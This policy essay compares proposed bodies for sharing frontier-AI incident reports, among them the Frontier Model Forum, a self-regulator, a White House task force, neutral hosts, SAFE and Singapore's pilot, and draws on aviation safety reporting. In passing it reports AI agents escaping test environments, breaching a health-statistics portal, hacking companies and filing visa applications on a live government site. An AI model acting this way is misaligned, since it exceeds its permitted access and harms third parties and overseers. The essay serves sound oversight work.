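In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models. Both relaxed some safeguards for the tests and published their results in August. Anthropic reported, for example, that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. Such tests can uncover flaws that a competitor never mentioned, so they partly check for omissions. But they examine models, not company records, so they could not have revealed the May message board. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also never available for a rival to test.

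Outsiders working inside a company can see more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared this to bank examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. These evaluators may well come across incidents that Anthropic has not shared with its competitors. To tell whether an incident had been shared, they would also need to know what Anthropic had sent to the Forum, and there is no public sign that they do.

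OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The assessors can therefore see withheld incidents only if their agreements cover them. The Hugging Face inquiry showed that a scope can leave out a lot, even when the investigators are capable and the company's staff are helpful.

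METR now works inside both companies, so it might notice a problem they share before either company does. Its confidentiality terms may stop it from telling one about the other. An exception for urgent dangers would make its position much more useful to the rest of the industry.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The effect will depend on what the auditors may inspect and who receives their findings. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer one that asks few questions. METR, by contrast, took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face attack.

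The task force has also told developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it is designing a process for these disclosures. This could give the government a second list of incidents to compare with what companies share among themselves, although the list would still depend on what each company noticed and chose to disclose.

As far as is publicly known, none of these outsiders is responsible for checking what a company withheld from its rivals. The embedded evaluators could do this with fairly small changes to their terms. They would need the company's internal list of incidents, a record of what it had sent to the Forum, and a written rule on which incidents members should share. They could pick a few incidents at random and ask the company to explain any it had withheld. They could publish only the percentage of eligible incidents that the company had reported,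 which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

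## Choosing who should run the exchange

A developer that wants to report a failure has to know whom to tell. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, only when a newspaper asked for comment. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, and a report to the Forum would have reached only the other five members.

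Several bodies could take on the job of receiving these reports, studying them and getting problems fixed. Most of them are still plans.

### A larger Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has the advantage of already existing. Its members have signed an agreement and used it, so a new participant could start receiving warnings without waiting for a law or a new institution. In its May brief, the Forum said it was exploring exchanges with governments and wanted to host safety tools that non-member companies could use.

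Enlarging the Forum would help developers who now get no warnings, but it would not make the Forum more independent. The companies that send in the reports would still pay the staff who read them. A Forum analyst who concluded that one member's tests were dangerous would be criticizing an employer to a board that included that employer's representative. Independence matters little for jailbreaks, which recipients can check themselves, but it matters more for patterns of failure, because someone has to decide which company's practices to examine.

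The Forum could reduce the problem by appointing independent directors or hiring an outside body to do the analysis, as the airlines did, but it has not announced either step.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulator, an industry body that sets rules for its own members. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called in July 2026 for a mostly industry-funded US organization to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed the three companies' work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. There was no public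 sign of a launch by early December.

The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, support outside testing and accredit auditors, according to a Chinese-language article by 李 (Li), *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Forum members decide for themselves what to share, but the incident rules could require a report whenever an agent escapes from a test, however minor the escape seems to the company.

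The founders' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which inspects US brokers and can fine or expel them. FINRA is effective because US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to it, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI version so far has neither mandatory membership nor this government oversight. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave, and Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the body would have.

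The three companies had wanted federal oversight. According to Li, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Oversight may still be possible. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization. If Clayton required independent directors and government access to incident reports as conditions, the organization would be much more like FINRA.

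Membership is another weakness, because the organizers do not expect to cover Meta or most open-model developers at first, though they could add them later if their models reach a capability threshold. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading US companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. That charge is easier to make against a body that writes rules for competitors than against one that only passes on warnings, so the three companies would be wise to keep the incident exchange separate from accrediting auditors and setting release standards.

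### The federal government

The White House's Super Intelligence Force could reach companies that the Forum does not, such as SpaceXAI and Nvidia, which signed the accord that the task force is now carrying out. Federal officials running the exchange could also warn hospitals and water companies, and compare a developer's report with what intelligence agencies already know.

The task force became interested in incident reports after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reported that the task force called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step but that it specified no penalties. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon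 official, is building the reporting system, which should give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

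Companies have reasons to be guarded about what they share with the task force. One of its four leaders is FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, whose agency can take AI developers to court. Aviation avoided sending pilots' reports to an enforcement agency by having NASA collect them. Defense and intelligence officials might also classify the most useful lessons, and most developers would then never see them.

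The task force seems to have recognized part of the problem. In mid-November it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software vendor Emergent. If that account is right, the advice reverses the threatening tone of October. But advice to federal agencies does not stop a state attorney general or an injured customer from suing. A developer would also want to know whether a report filed during the 12 months stays protected after they end.

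The separate federal guidance on agents could confuse companies about where to report an incident. Hoefer explains that the guidance covers cases where an agent crosses a boundary by itself and excludes those where an attacker's instructions are the primary cause. A jailbreak would therefore be reported to Michael's system, while an agent's escape without outside help might fall under both. Developers often cannot tell which kind of incident they have until they have investigated it, so a single place to report both kinds would be better.

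Companies would probably tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more, since it cannot punish them. But some members of the group planning the Standards Authority doubt that the center has the resources for the growing amount of testing, and they have not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. Analyzing incidents would add to the center's workload.

Two proposals in Congress are relevant to this channel. Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* describes a draft bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran that would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to alert Congress to the most serious ones, but neither step would warn other developers.

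The other proposal, a June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would give legal protection to companies cooperating on AI security. A company that receives information would qualify only if it used the information for security and had internal controls against other uses. This would give legal force to something like the Forum's list of permitted uses, which now depends on a private contract.

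### A neutral host

In aviation, MITRE and NASA read sensitive reports, and they neither compete with the companies involved nor have the power to punish them. No member of the Forum can do this for the others, because the members compete with one another. A similar body for AI could combine reports from several developers and tell all of them about a problem without naming the source.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub. It would borrow from NASA's reporting system for pilots and from the CVE list, a public catalog of software flaws that MITRE runs with federal money. The hub would accept reports of actual harm and of "hazards", which are situations likely to cause harm. An AI agent's escape from a test could therefore be reported even if it harmed nobody.

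Other researchers also want reports to go to someone outside the company. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, supports combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. A neutral host could take all of them, so a bank that had a problem with its AI assistant could report it directly instead of relying on the developer to pass it on. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and examines design choices, including whether a regulator or a non-regulatory agency runs the system.

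As a start, MITRE launched a scheme in October 2024 for companies to share anonymized accounts of AI incidents. The scheme does much less than ASIAS does with airlines' routine data.

The host also needs funding that doesn't compromise its neutrality. Government funding can be unreliable. In April 2025, the federal contract for the CVE list nearly lapsed before the government extended it. Fees from developers would avoid that risk but make the host dependent on the companies it studies. A mixture of government funding and developer fees, fixed for several years, seems safest. The host would also need staff who can judge whether a virology result is alarming, and it would have to compete with the high salaries AI companies pay them.

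Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests a different kind of host, a mutual insurer owned by the developers it insures. It would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Because each developer would pay part of the cost of the others' accidents, it would have a good reason to look closely at their practices. But a developer might not report a near miss that caused no losses if it expected a frank report to raise its premiums.

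### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Forum, the Standards Authority and the White House accord concentrate on the largest developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting too. Its most worrying example is a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Frontier developers might not see such a worm, because the models run on other people's machines.

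The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would cover both open and closed systems. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations led by Nvidia, backs it. Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the draft calls for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to any organization affected, and joint analysis without blame. Reviews would examine the model and the tools, monitoring and staff around it.

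This would suit a failure caused by careless permissions, which fits none of the Forum's categories. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, says that when an agent misuses its access, there may be no flaw to patch and no identifier to publish. An agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary is even less likely to become public, yet other companies running similar agents could learn from it.

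SAFE has too many participants to be a good place to share working jailbreaks. Its size also makes candor harder, since a company's customers and suppliers may be in the same group. The draft promises independent governance and says no single vendor should control the findings. Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies that would be reporting, so that promise needs to be in the rules before anyone reports a serious failure. In August, the backers were still inviting proposals on how the exchange should work.

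### Singapore's international pilot

Companies can share information across borders through any of these bodies, but governments have no organized way to do so yet. Australia had to learn about an attack on its health system from an American company's email. On October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which interested countries would exchange information about AI incidents and near misses. Wong cited international aviation as the model, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

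The countries would first agree on common incident categories and on what to share, then test a secure way to exchange it. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures. A government's own records would therefore provide some of the independent evidence that a developers' exchange lacks.

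Wong proposed the pilot at a meeting of the European Commission and 22 countries, and described it as a first step before considering any wider framework. Starting with a few willing countries is sensible, because categories are easier to agree on than a treaty. But companies may worry that what they tell one government in confidence will reach another that is investigating them, so the pilot would need a rule against passing on a company's report for enforcement. It would also achieve much less without the United States, where most frontier developers are.

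### The dispute over mandatory reporting

The Forum wants precise definitions of a reportable incident, with most near misses left to voluntary channels. It also wants deadlines that leave time for proper analysis, because a hurried report may be wrong.

GovAI disagrees about near misses. Its September brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandatory reporting include them, along with incidents that models cause during training, testing and use inside the company. GovAI's other recommendations deal with what happens after a report:

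- Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Developers should have to preserve specified data, and it should be easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
- Governments should try out safe harbors, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
- Developers should have to plan how they will fix a failure, and someone should check that they do it and that the rest of the industry learns the lesson.

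The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the country's AI safety rules. Others include the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, weak controls on models before release, and too little protection for whistleblowers. The committee praises the UK's AI Security Institute but stresses that it is not a regulator. The committee believes voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the company and the government disagree about a model's safety.

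The events of 2026 support GovAI's position on near misses. Fischer and Presta found that no escape by an AI agent so far had clearly met California's legal definition of a reportable incident. New York's and Illinois's laws, which take effect at the start of 2027, set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. If reporting near misses stays voluntary, developers will not have to report most escapes.

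The Forum's worry about deadlines looks weaker after the Australian case. OpenAI apologized for waiting until it had finished its own investigation and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A regulator can ask for a few lines within 72 hours and a full analysis a month later.

The Forum's concern about the volume of reports is reasonable, though. The federal guidance on agents defines a near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of an incident. A company that runs thousands of agents could find such events every day, and a law that required companies to report each one would produce more reports than anyone could read.

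Aviation shows how to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. US operators must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and a short list of other events, some of which harm nobody. For example, they must report when the crew of an aircraft flying under instrument rules receives a collision-avoidance order and has to follow it to avert a substantial risk of collision. The crew can also describe the event to NASA, and the FAA may not use that account to punish them. Most other close calls are reported only to the voluntary programs.

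The event triggers the duty to notify the NTSB, so a pilot does not create that duty by writing to NASA. AI laws could work the same way. If an agent reached the internet from an offline test, the developer would have to report the incident whether or not it had told the Forum. Sharing could still hurt the company by proving when it knew. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a cautious lawyer might advise waiting to share. Barring regulators from using the exchange's copy of a report as evidence would solve most of this problem.

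Aviation's experience also supports GovAI's call for independent investigation. The NTSB could blame the FAA for the Washington collision because it is separate from both the FAA and the airlines. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, but plaintiffs may use its investigators' factual findings. By contrast, when outsiders investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had to agree with OpenAI on which questions to ask. None of the proposed AI exchanges is known to have the NTSB's power to demand records and choose its own questions.

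A reasonable law would therefore require companies to report a few clearly defined kinds of near miss and leave the rest to a protected voluntary channel. GovAI is right to suggest piloting the safe harbor, because nobody knows how much more companies would disclose under it. To find out, those running the pilot could check whether companies had already reported the incidents that outsiders discover.

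### Who has to fix the problem

The Forum warns in its brief that an institution can receive reports without being able to act on them. For more than a decade, the controllers in Washington received reports they could not act on.

The response to a safety report depends on who runs the exchange. For example, a developer might report that agents can escape from an offline test through the server that supplies the agents' software, when several other companies use the same kind of server.

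| Host | Who would fix the other companies' servers | What happens if a company does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Forum | Each member, if it chooses to | Nothing, under the published terms |
| Standards Authority | Members, if the body makes the fix a standard | Unknown, since it has announced no enforcement powers |
| Federal task force | Each company, after a government warning | Unclear, since the task force has specified no penalties |
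| Neutral host | Each company, after an alert | The host can repeat the warning or publish it |
| SAFE | Any organization that follows its guidance | Nothing, under the draft principles |
| Singapore's pilot | Companies, if their own governments pass on the warning | It depends on each country's law |

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have a government agency run the exchange. Developers would notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could investigate and then order every relevant developer, including those that had no incident, to change its security and safety procedures. This is the most reliable way to get all the servers fixed, but it is also the most dangerous if the agency is wrong, because one bad order would spread the same mistake to every company at once.

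Aviation has a milder rule. The Transportation Department can refuse an NTSB recommendation, but it must reply formally within 90 days and say whether it will carry it out, which makes clear who is responsible for a refusal. CAST gets a similar result by putting the people who choose a safety measure in the same group as many of those who must adopt it.

An AI exchange could adopt the reply rule without a new law, although the 90-day deadline would be far too long. Each company would name an executive to answer serious warnings within, say, two weeks. The executive would say whether the company had fixed the problem, was not affected, or had accepted the risk, and explain why. The host would keep the answers and publish how many were late. Forum members could add this rule to their agreement now. A neutral host would be better at judging whether the answers were true, but only a government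 could do much about a company that kept giving bad answers.
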